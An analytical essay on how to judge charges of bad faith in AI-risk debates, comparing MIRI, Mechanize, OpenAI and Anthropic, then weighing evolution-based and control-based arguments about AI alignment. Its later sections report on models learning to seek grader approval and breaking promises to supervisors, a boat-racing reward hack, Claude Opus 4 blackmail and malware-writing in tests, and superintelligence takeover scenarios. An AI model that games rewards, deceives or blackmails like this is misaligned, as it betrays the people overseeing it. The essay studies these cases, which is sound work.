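Suppose someone says of a researcher, "She only thinks AI is safe because she owns shares in an AI company." A share register can confirm that she owns the shares, but she might think the same without them. Critics often treat proof that a researcher owns shares as proof that the shares influenced her view.

An accusation that someone argued from the conclusion is a claim about the past, and it needs evidence like any other. The evidence should show whether the person would have said something else if the facts had been different. We can't test that directly, so we have to rely on indirect signs.

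### What the signs are worth

One test is whether a person held a view before having any stake in it, because a later stake can't have produced the view. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a founder got his optimism about AI from his company. If he did, there might be a 10 per cent chance of finding a clear statement of the same optimism from before he thought of starting the company. If he didn't, the chance might be 70 per cent. Finding such a statement should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that his optimism came from the company from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

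But a stake can preserve a belief that it didn't create. A man who buys a house by a river because he thinks the river never floods held that belief before he had a stake in it. Once he owns the house, he has a reason to ignore the water marks on the wall. Money is only one kind of stake. Yudkowsky, in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, accused the funder Open Philanthropy of reaching earnest but self-serving conclusions about when advanced AI would arrive. He wanted to judge the funder's views only by opinions from before ChatGPT, because the chatbot had changed which opinions about AI would earn people contempt.

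People also look at what someone loses by holding a view. Someone who loses money or friends over an opinion probably holds it sincerely, since a liar could have picked a safer one. However, an opinion about AI that loses a person one set of friends often gains them another, so we have to weigh the losses against the gains.

A change of mind against one's own interests is usually better evidence, because something other than those interests must have caused it. But such changes are easy to report selectively. If, out of 1,000 AI researchers, 20 become worried and 20 stop worrying, all for no good reason, a newspaper that interviews only the newly worried will seem to have found a trend.

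Conceding a point suggests that a person isn't just picking whatever supports their conclusion, but only if the concession weakens their case. A car dealer may point out a scratch on the door to make a buyer trust him about the gearbox.

Finally, people occasionally admit that they chose their conclusion before they had an argument for it. They seldom gain much by saying so, which makes the admission believable. Still, people's memories of their own motives are unreliable, and a story about a past mistake can flatter the person who has since corrected it.

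None of these signs is decisive, because people can deceive themselves even when doing so loses them money. A woman who thinks of herself as the only honest person in her field may give up a large salary to keep thinking so. Her sacrifice is evidence that she isn't acting from greed, but she may still be acting from pride.

### The quarrel over Mechanize and MIRI

People used most of these signs in early 2026, in replies to Nick Laing's complaint about the Mechanize essay and its authors' business. Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged Vasco Grilo to repost *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answered that the same suspicion applies to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

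According to Bouchard, MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. Bouchard also thought their experience was of little use elsewhere, while Mechanize's founders could easily move into AI safety. Bouchard didn't believe money had shaped Yudkowsky's views, and only wanted to know why people accused one side and not the other.

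Several people disputed the comparison. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, and could presumably return to the industry. One commenter had earned nearly as much as Soares as an intern at MIRI, and by their own account a rather unproductive one. The same person added that Matthew Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Someone else replied that even the lower salaries were far above what most charitable work pays, so people on both sides gain from the belief that AI is extremely important. That seems right, but a shared interest is no reason to discount one side more than the other.

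Another commenter argued that a small chance of a fortune is a weaker motive than it looks. A common assumption is that welfare rises with the logarithm of spending. Doubling one's income for certain is then worth ln 2, or 0.69, while a 1 per cent chance of multiplying it by 100 is worth 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, although the average gain in money is almost the same. The arithmetic is correct, but people who start companies may care more about large fortunes than this assumption implies.

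Both of the main targets replied. Barnett called the claim that money meaningfully influenced Yudkowsky very weak. He found the charge more plausible in his own case, because he stood to gain far more, but said it didn't match his experience. By his account, he had formed his core views before he could profit much from them, had argued against AI risk in hundreds of comments and conversations since at least 2023, and had not intended to start a company until very shortly before Mechanize. He said that if he had been reasoning from self-interest, he could have kept quiet or started a company that advertised its concern for safety.

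Yudkowsky replied that he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice. In 2001 he realised that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right, and told MIRI's main funder, who had been backing a plan to build AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he announced that safety research would not finish in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the public. He also mentioned a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, and said he understood it was partly meant to give him enough savings to feel freer to speak or change his mind.

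### MIRI's accounts

Bouchard was right about the salaries. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces data from the charity's tax filings, lists $599,970 for Yudkowsky in 2024 and $236,614 for Soares, not counting benefits. It is less clear whether the money depends on fear of AI.

| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Donations to MIRI | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
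| 2020 | $149,829 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million |

In 2024, MIRI's donations were slightly less than Yudkowsky's pay. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that its investments brought in more than donations did, about $894,000. It ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets, enough to cover roughly three more years of losses at the 2024 rate. MIRI could therefore have announced that AI was safe without immediately running out of money.

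But the money in that account came from donors, who presumably gave because they feared what AI might do. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its largest contributors as Open Philanthropy and an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021. If the institute stopped believing in the danger, it would eventually need new donors or a new purpose. Bouchard's claim is therefore plausible over the long run, though too strong over the short run.

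The table also shows that Yudkowsky's pay tripled between 2022 and 2023, about two decades after he began to worry about AI, so the high salary can't have caused the worry. From 2018 to 2022 he wasn't MIRI's best-paid employee. In 2021 MIRI paid the programmer Edward Kmett $599,902, more than three times what it paid Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky also wrote that in earlier years he had been "not paid very much at all". The filings list about $103,000 for him in 2014 and $125,000 in 2018, which is modest pay for the software industry around San Francisco, but not for most other work. He may have meant the years before 2014, for which the filings give no individual figures.

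The gift is harder to check because it didn't pass through MIRI and so wouldn't appear in its accounts. Readers have only Yudkowsky's word for it. One commenter first explained the $600,000 salary by saying that a donor had asked for it, to make Yudkowsky rich enough to announce that AI was safe. The commenter corrected this after Yudkowsky replied, because the gift was separate from the salary. Even if Yudkowsky's account is accurate, the gift protects him only against losing income. He is probably the world's best-known predictor of AI doom, and he would lose much of that standing if he changed his mind now.

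### What happened in 2001

The records confirm that Yudkowsky changed direction, but more slowly and less completely than his 2026 comment suggests. According to MIRI's own history, he and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans, and he realised the danger some time between 2000 and 2003. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long design for a benevolent AI.

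He still intended to build one. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose on the organisation's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So in 2001 Yudkowsky added safety to his goal of building AI quickly. MIRI's 2024 return still lists building such a system "as necessary" among its charitable purposes, although MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until the safety problem has been solved.

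The best evidence about this period is Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, on Read the Sequences, which he wrote long before anyone was arguing about his salary. In it, he describes his younger self with some exasperation. In 2001 he had not admitted that his earlier plan was a serious mistake. He treated safe AI as a contingency plan, went over his old arguments against restricting technology, and meant to start coding as soon as there was enough money. Because his opinion shifted gradually, he could adjust the justification at each step while keeping the basic strategy. In another essay on the site, he says he finally saw the size of his error in late 2002.

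Yudkowsky had warned others in 2007 against writing the conclusion first, and here he admits with unusual frankness that he had protected a conclusion of his own. The admission makes his change of mind more believable, because someone inventing a flattering history would probably have left out the two years of stalling.

Yudkowsky's change of mind went against his public position and the purpose of an organisation he had just founded, and he risked losing his main supporter. But MIRI had few other donors to disappoint, because it began accepting donations only in April 2001, ten days before he released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. The episode shows that at 21 he could give up a belief he had built his life around, but it's weaker evidence that he could do the same at 46, as a famous author.

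The second change is also well documented. MIRI dates its leaders' loss of confidence in their research to 2020 and its shift to public communication to 2023. Giving up on years of one's own work is painful, and few people do it for money. However, Yudkowsky became more alarmed, so we can learn little from this change about whether he could announce that the danger was small.

He criticized Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, its largest grant up to then. This is some further evidence that he doesn't simply say what donors want to hear.

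### Barnett's earlier views

Barnett's dates can also be checked. *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a page of short posts he started in 2020, includes a 25 April 2024 entry listing views that made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. In it, he mentions that he already spent a lot of time arguing against AI risk. Mechanize launched a year later, in April 2025.

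In a 2023 comment, he described a future in which AI systems gradually take over the economy, people hand them power, and the systems eventually stop listening, leaving humans powerless or extinct. He called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad", and wasn't sure what to do about it. A critic later compared this comment with his more recent writing, in which he wants to speed up AI, and suggested that he had talked himself into his new position.

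Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than the critic thought. He still considered the scenario his best guess at how things could go wrong. He said he had chosen his words poorly and should have distinguished between AI systems seizing power by force, which he thinks is bad, and people willingly handing them power, which he thinks is probably good or at least neutral.

That may be true, though a reader of the 2023 comment would have had little reason to think so. There is good evidence that Barnett doubted AI doom before his company existed, but weaker evidence that he was enthusiastic about acceleration by then. The essay that Laing distrusted mainly defends the doubts, so the timing helps Barnett on the point where he most needs support.

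Barnett has also faced hostility while holding this view. He reports in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI start-up. But the insult was a response to the company rather than to the opinions he held before it, and he may have gained admirers elsewhere.

Barnett's concessions are more informative. He grants that there is a credible risk that AI will drive humanity to extinction, though he thinks it is small. He also gives a median date of around 2045 for AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. A founder who wanted to excite investors would have a motive to choose an earlier date. But a later date makes the danger seem less urgent, so he would also have a motive to choose a later one.

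Barnett is also open about his values. He writes that human extinction would be very bad but would not destroy everything of value, because AI systems could have lives that matter too. He would accept losing the world we know in exchange for progress, and he thinks our ancestors were right to do the same when they took up farming. These values probably explain his support for acceleration at least as well as the company does. Someone who agreed with all his forecasts but rejected these values could want AI to slow down.

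Barnett also argued, more generally, that one essay hardly affects his wealth, so he has little financial reason to write it, just as a billionaire loses almost nothing by voting for higher taxes. He thinks friends and colleagues influence people far more than money does. This is a decent reply to the charge that he wrote the essay for profit, but a weaker reply to the charge of bias, since people can be most careless about their beliefs when being wrong does them no harm. Nobody in the exchange asked when he made his friends, which matters if friends influence people more than money does.

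A commenter found Barnett's defence convincing as a reply to the charge of deception but thought it missed the point about motivated reasoning. The commenter wrote that people reason that way largely to deceive themselves and to keep their story about themselves coherent, and may make substantial sacrifices to do it. The same point applies to Yudkowsky. The records make it unlikely that Barnett's doubts came from Mechanize or that Yudkowsky's fears came from a large salary, but they don't show that either man would now notice if he were wrong.

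Laing conceded that the point about MIRI's pay was fair but still thought the founders of an AI company had the stronger incentive. Bouchard regretted that the essay had by then received so many comments about money and only one about its substance. A moderator eventually suggested that people spend more time on the arguments.

### OpenAI's case for building sooner

In the quarrel over Mechanize, people looked for evidence of motive in what the two men had said earlier, but OpenAI's critics look at what the company did afterwards. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than humans. He wrote that AGI could come soon or late, that the step from there to much more powerful systems could be slow or fast, and that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations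 was soon and slow.

The reasoning depends on a compute overhang, a stock of computer chips much larger than AI developers are using. Suppose the world's supply of suitable chips doubles every year. If a company builds the first AGI now and needs every available chip to run it, nobody will be able to run a system on 32 times as many chips for another five years. If the company finds the same method five years later, the 32-fold supply will already exist, and the system could expand to use it almost at once. Building sooner would therefore give people more time to adapt.

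In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand global chip production. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Critics concluded that the 2023 argument had been a pretext.

The timing gives them some support, because OpenAI had been trying to build AGI since 2015 and would have found the opposite conclusion very inconvenient. But wanting more chips doesn't prove Altman was insincere. He may have changed his mind, or have believed the argument and still felt he had to keep up with competitors. Suppose a reader thinks there was a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI would pursue the chips if the argument was a pretext, and a 60 per cent chance if it was sincere. If the reader started at even odds, they should now be 60 per cent confident that it was a pretext.

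A more direct objection doesn't require knowing what Altman believed. According to the argument, the transition would be slow because the supply of chips would grow slowly. If OpenAI and others speed up production so that the supply quadruples every year, it will reach 32 times its starting level in two and a half years instead of five, cutting the extra time in half.

A defender could answer that chips create an overhang only if they sit unused, and OpenAI uses its chips as they arrive. That answer keeps the argument technically intact, but avoiding an overhang was meant to gain time, and rapid growth in chips still uses that time up. In this case the company's later conduct bears on its argument because it makes one of the premises less likely to be true, and this would be equally so if everything the company said in 2023 had been sincere.

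In the comments on *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech conspiracy?*, one reader thought Altman's behaviour fitted someone who had exaggerated the danger of AI to win support for OpenAI, then played it down once that became more profitable. The reply was that Altman probably believed what he said in 2015, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and his view was not surprising. Both explanations fit his public statements, so we can't tell from those alone which is right.

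### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

He was responding to an essay in *Import AI 431* by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but Clark writes that when we look closely at modern AI, we find "true creatures". He calls himself an optimist about the technology who is also "deeply afraid". He wants the public to demand that companies like his publish data on jobs, mental health and AI systems that don't behave as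 intended.

Clark writes in his essay that many people desperately want to believe AI is just a tool, and that some are spending enormous sums to persuade the rest of us. So each man explained the other side's position by its wishes or its money.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks's post about a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He said the company would prefer a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that it had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

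These points come from an interested party, but anyone can check the exemption in the law, and it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic was trying to crush start-ups. It is weaker evidence against the subtler charge that Anthropic wanted an advantage over its larger rivals. Safety reporting rules are easiest to follow for a company that already does the reporting, so they may still give Anthropic that advantage.

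The timing is also evidence in Clark's favour. In December 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, he and Amodei wrote about a program that they and their OpenAI colleagues had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned it the most points. Clark recalls Amodei saying that the boat "explains the safety problem". So they didn't invent their concern to help Anthropic, though they already worked at OpenAI, which presented itself as unusually careful.

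Clark's remarks about Anthropic's own product are less useful as evidence of motive. He writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had just released, showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes seemed to know it was an AI system. This could be read as an admission against interest, since customers may not want an unsettling product, or as advertising, since a frightening machine sounds powerful. If an honest company and a scheming one are equally likely to publish such a statement, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the statement doesn't help us tell which kind of company Anthropic is.

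Sacks was right that Anthropic openly wanted regulation, but he gave little evidence that its fear was a tactic. He was also a longtime technology investor with interests of his own, so a reader who distrusts Clark because of his shares has similar reason to distrust Sacks.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, are the best-known people to have changed their minds against their apparent interests. Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He said part of him regretted his life's work, and later explained that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google. Bengio told the BBC the same month that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

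Their changes of mind are stronger evidence than the worries of people who were always worried, because both had their pride as a reason to keep believing that their research was good for the world. They also said what had changed their minds, mainly how capable the new chatbots were, so others can judge whether that was a good reason.

Hinton's sacrifice was limited, however. He was 75 and could afford to retire, and his warnings made him much more famous. Bengio has said that he should have taken the danger seriously sooner, and that researchers naturally want to feel good about their work. He has also said that thinking about his young grandson's future helped change his mind. A critic could attribute his earlier calm to wanting to feel good about his work and his present fear to concern for his grandson, but the critic still wouldn't know which was justified.

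We should also count the people who didn't change their minds. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who went on dismissing the idea that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, but he had as much experience of the technology as they did. "Two of the three prizewinners became worried" is a fairer summary than "the godfathers of AI are worried".

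### False charges and irrelevant ones

A charge of bad faith can fail because it is false, or because it is true but makes no difference to the argument. People often confuse these two defenses when they defend themselves. If Barnett shows that he held his views before he founded Mechanize, he has answered a charge against himself, but he hasn't made his essay's argument any sounder.

"Bad faith" also covers accusations that differ greatly in seriousness. Having a stake in a conclusion is common, being biased by it is somewhat less common, and saying things one doesn't believe is much rarer. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with a large stake are at least slightly biased by it, and that 10 per cent of those biased people are also insincere. Then learning that someone has a large stake justifies only about 8 per cent confidence that they are both biased and insincere. Laing showed that Mechanize's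 founders had a stake, and wrote as though that cast doubt on their good faith. Sacks went further and called Anthropic's fear a strategy.

A false charge should be withdrawn, because it wrongs the accused and misleads anyone who has to rely on their word. If the charge is true, the reader has to work out which parts of the argument depend on that word. OpenAI published a video of the boat, so anyone can watch it go round in circles, whatever Anthropic hopes to gain from regulation. But Clark's claim that situational awareness had jumped in a new model came from Anthropic's own tests, so a reader has good reason to ask what the company wanted to find.

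## One argument for AI danger and one against it, with and without their origins

Evolution is central to the dispute between the Mechanize essay and the book it attacks, but Nick Laing and the people who answered him wrote far more about salaries. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI training, like evolution, doesn't reliably produce minds that want what the process selected for. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that training controls an AI much more finely than evolution controls a brain, and that repeated improvement has worked so far. Critics have accused both sides of starting from the conclusion. A reader can first judge each argument without considering who made it, then see what knowing that changes.

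### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their reasoning in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel that hides nuts is more likely to survive the winter and breed. But squirrels don't hide nuts in order to breed, and may not know that the nuts will feed them later. They have an urge to hide nuts, which was much easier for evolution to produce than a brain that plans for winter. Our ancestors' taste for sugar evolved similarly, when sweet food was usually nourishing. Technology has since let people satisfy that taste without getting the nourishment. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the example of sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value.

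AI training also works on outward results. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the model's error on some examples, then adjusts them all slightly:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

The slope is how fast the error rises as that parameter rises. After many repetitions, the model gives good answers. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they don't write the model's aims into it.

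In this argument, an AI "wants" something if it tends to bring that thing about in many different situations, whatever it may or may not feel. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but produced people who want other things, such as sweet food, that merely used to help.
2. AI training is like evolution in the way that matters, because it strengthens whatever gets good scores, and nobody specifies the aims behind the behaviour.
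3. Many different aims would get good scores in training, and most of them would lead an AI to act against its developers' wishes once it had much more power.
4. Training doesn't reliably pick out the intended aims from the rest.
5. Developers can't correct the aims of an AI that is already strong enough to kill everyone.
6. Therefore, a superintelligent AI built by present methods would almost certainly not want what its developers intended.

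To support the claim in their book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that such an AI would kill us. They compare us to orangutans, whose forests people destroy without wishing the animals harm.

### The argument from control

Barnett and colleagues accept that evolution and gradient descent both make repeated adjustments towards a goal, but see few other similarities. Evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. They compare this to training a program that will itself train a neural network. We shouldn't be surprised if the final network has quirks that nobody could foresee, but we can learn little from this about training a network directly.

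They think that gradient descent is more like human learning, which also works directly on the connections that determine behaviour. If everyone around a child thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will very probably grow up to think so too. Together with their case for repeated improvement, this gives:

1. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model.
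2. The more finely a process controls a mind, the more closely the mind's aims match what its trainers intend.
3. Human learning also has fine control, and people usually acquire the values they are raised with.
4. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, developers made models much more controllable by finding faults and fixing them.
5. AI will spend a long time strong enough to show serious faults but too weak to defeat us.
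6. What developers learn during that time will still work on stronger AI.
7. Therefore, developers can probably give even a superintelligent AI the aims they intend.

The conclusion needs the sixth premise, which the essay doesn't state. Barnett and colleagues mainly set out to show that the case for doom fails, which is easier because they only have to cast serious doubt on one premise of the argument from evolution.

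### Who can check the premises

| Who can check | Argument from evolution | Argument from control |
|---|---|---|
| A lay reader | People want many things that don't help them pass on their genes | Chatbots follow instructions much better than they used to |
| A specialist | Whether models with different aims can get the same scores | Whether finer control brings a model's aims closer to its developers' intentions |
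| Nobody yet, so the reader depends on the author's judgement | The likeness to evolution is the one that matters; the intended aims are a tiny target; there will be only one try | The likeness to human learning is the one that matters; the middle period will be long; its lessons will carry over |

The lay reader's row is less reliable than it looks, because each side chose its own examples. Yudkowsky and Soares write about sugar, but they could have written about parents' love for their children, which still does roughly what evolution selected it for. Barnett and colleagues write about moneylending. A forum user called S.K., who annotated their essay line by line, answered with extramarital sex, which many societies have condemned without stopping it. Upbringing may determine what people call wrong more reliably than it determines what they do, and we would care mostly about what a superintelligence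 does.

### What finer control achieves

The difference in control is very large. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's language models, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the DNA.

Other critics had already explained why this might matter. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die. Evolution only slightly changes which traits the next generation has. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a program that plays Pac-Man, from the outer algorithm that edits it. For humans, the outer algorithm is evolution and the inner one is the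 brain. Evolution couldn't directly edit a person's brain to correct a craving for sweets, whereas gradient descent can change any part of a model.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant the difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that our ancestors did better if they looked friendly. Evolution had too few genes to encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make many of them really be good friends. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce a friendly manner without any friendliness behind it, just as a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

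Fine control may not be enough. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 conversations. In 990 of them, the most helpful answer is also the most pleasing one. In the other ten, the two answers differ, and the graders wrongly prefer the pleasing one in seven. A model that aims to help wins approval 993 times, and one that aims to please wins it 997 times. The more precisely training fits the model to the scores, the more likely the model is to gain those four extra approvals. So the second premise of the argument from control is true if it is about what the graders reward, but doubtful if it is about what the developers intend.

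The developers could hire better graders. If the graders got all ten conversations right, helping would score 1,000 and pleasing 990. Being able to correct the test is a big advantage over evolution, where nobody could notice that people were eating too much sugar and change what was rewarded. Some critics therefore prefer to compare training to dog breeding, where people chose what to reward and mostly got animals that are friendly to humans. But better graders help only with mistakes they can recognise, in situations they can set up, and nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to seize power in order to mark it down for taking it.

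Yudkowsky and Soares's answer also creates a difficulty for them. If gradient descent is so unlike evolution that we shouldn't expect it to repeat evolution's successes, such as honesty and love, why should we expect it to repeat the failures? They could reply that a particular success depends on many details, while there are countless ways to miss a target. That is reasonable if the target is small, but then their argument depends on the target's size, and evolution provides little evidence about that.

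This matters because the argument moves from "not reliably" in its fourth premise to "almost certainly not" in its conclusion. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, the book calls an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The number of possible aims can't establish this. If a million sets of aims would get good scores and only one is the intended set, training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it only if all the sets are equally likely. Training starts from an enormous amount of human writing and tends to favour simpler patterns, so some aims are much more likely than others. We can investigate whether that favours the intended aims by studying AI training, without reference to squirrels.

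The comparison with human learning is no more secure. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that gradient descent corresponds to human evolution, and that human learning corresponds to how a trained model learns from the text it is given. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that empathy came partly from a shortcut. A person can use their own brain to imagine what someone else feels because both brains are of the same kind. A language model doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't use this shortcut in the same way. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, moral education works on children partly because of what evolution had already given them.

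### Experiments on what models learn to want

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training will often teach a model to do what makes people say it is helpful, rather than what helps. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave alike whenever the graders are right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy learned that its automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

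They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 sets of coding tasks, where the conflict was over style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the conflict was between two parties who weren't graders, the versions differed much less. The researchers also tested an open model that others had trained to cheat on tests. That model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

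This is good evidence for the third and fourth premises of the argument from evolution. Models with different aims can look the same in training, and more training took this one further from what its developers would have wanted. But the aim it acquired, to do whatever the grader rewards, was easy to understand. People had warned for years that models might learn it, and it is not strange in the way a peacock's tail is. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", and the experiment gives that claim little support. A defender of the argument from control could even say that OpenAI got exactly what it trained for and should train for something better.

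The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blogger called vigji describes repeating the experiment with Olmo 3 as a project on a training course. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. *Physics of RL* might offer one explanation. It uses a simple mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. If o3 trained on a wider range of tasks than Olmo did, both results could be right. For now, we should be fairly confident that training can produce a model that pursues its grader's approval, and much less confident about how often it does.

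The o3 versions lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. Claude Opus 4 was a released model, however, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the model's blackmail in a test mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive. Barnett and colleagues could cite this as a human fault whose cause engineers found and tried to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite it as an aim that nobody at Anthropic intended, learned from text that nobody had thought to worry about. Both descriptions are accurate, so the finding doesn't favour either argument much.

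### Whether fixing faults will be enough

The two sides disagree most sharply about the "one try". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, and after that the ideas have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be a sharp line between before and after. They argue that AI systems will spend time in the same position as Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They also imagine people genetically engineering humans to be cleverer over many generations. The enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, but there would be plenty of time to notice problems before then.

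Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if we tried to enslave young dragons, it wouldn't matter how quickly they grew, because once grown they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether slow growth would make them safer. The same objection applies to their own example of generations of enhanced humans, who don't exist either.

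Yudkowsky and Soares still have a point without the dragons. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could win if it tried. Slow improvement gives engineers more practice, but the practice helps only if a weaker system's faults are visible and resemble those of a stronger one. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that these conditions will hold. If developers catch a reward-seeking model misbehaving and train it to stop, it may learn only what graders reward in that setting. Its behaviour would then improve in every later test while its aim stayed the same.

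Developers have a mixed record so far of fixing faults in their models. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an early version of Claude Opus 4 that faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic said the released version behaved roughly in line with other models, which is the kind of repair Barnett and colleagues have in mind. But Anthropic also reported, in a passage the supplement quotes in a note, that extreme actions such as blackmail, though rare and hard to elicit, were still more common in the final version than in earlier models.

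*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints where it can stop a dangerous AI. People would have to build the system, give it resources, perhaps give it access to weapons, and fail to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would help much once a superintelligence exists, since it could probably get resources and manipulate people without anyone's permission. This supports the idea that developers must do most of the work beforehand, but it doesn't show that the work will fail. People could also decide at the first checkpoint not to build the system.

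If we set aside who made the two arguments, the argument from evolution gives good reason to doubt that present methods are reliable, but not to think they will almost certainly fail. The argument from control answers the claim that failure is almost certain. It also concludes that developers can probably succeed, but that conclusion assumes that the middle period will be long and that lessons will carry over, and the argument offers little support for the second assumption.

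### Putting the names back

Restoring the names makes no difference to the premises about evolution and gradient descent. Both sides say that gradient descent adjusts every parameter and that evolution doesn't. They want opposite conclusions, so neither side's motive can explain the agreement. Pope published his objection to the analogy two years before Mechanize existed, so anyone who suspects that Barnett and colleagues thought of it to protect their company can read his version instead.

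The names matter more for the premises in the bottom row of the table, because readers can check those least and the people making each argument have the strongest motives to believe them. If the middle period is short or its lessons don't carry over, Mechanize's founders are helping to build something dangerous, and they have money and pride at stake in not believing that. Yudkowsky and Soares have their reputations at stake, because if the intended aims aren't such a small target, they have spent years frightening people more than they should have.

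Motives could also affect the choice of examples. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of misbehaviour and, as anyone would expect, no conversations in which nothing went wrong. They do acknowledge that the list is lopsided towards Claude, which they say is because Anthropic is the only company setting up the relevant tests. If so, the list makes Anthropic's models look worse than others and may also leave out failures that other companies didn't look for. In their examples of cars, planes and Microsoft, Barnett and colleagues chose the safer-looking comparison each time.

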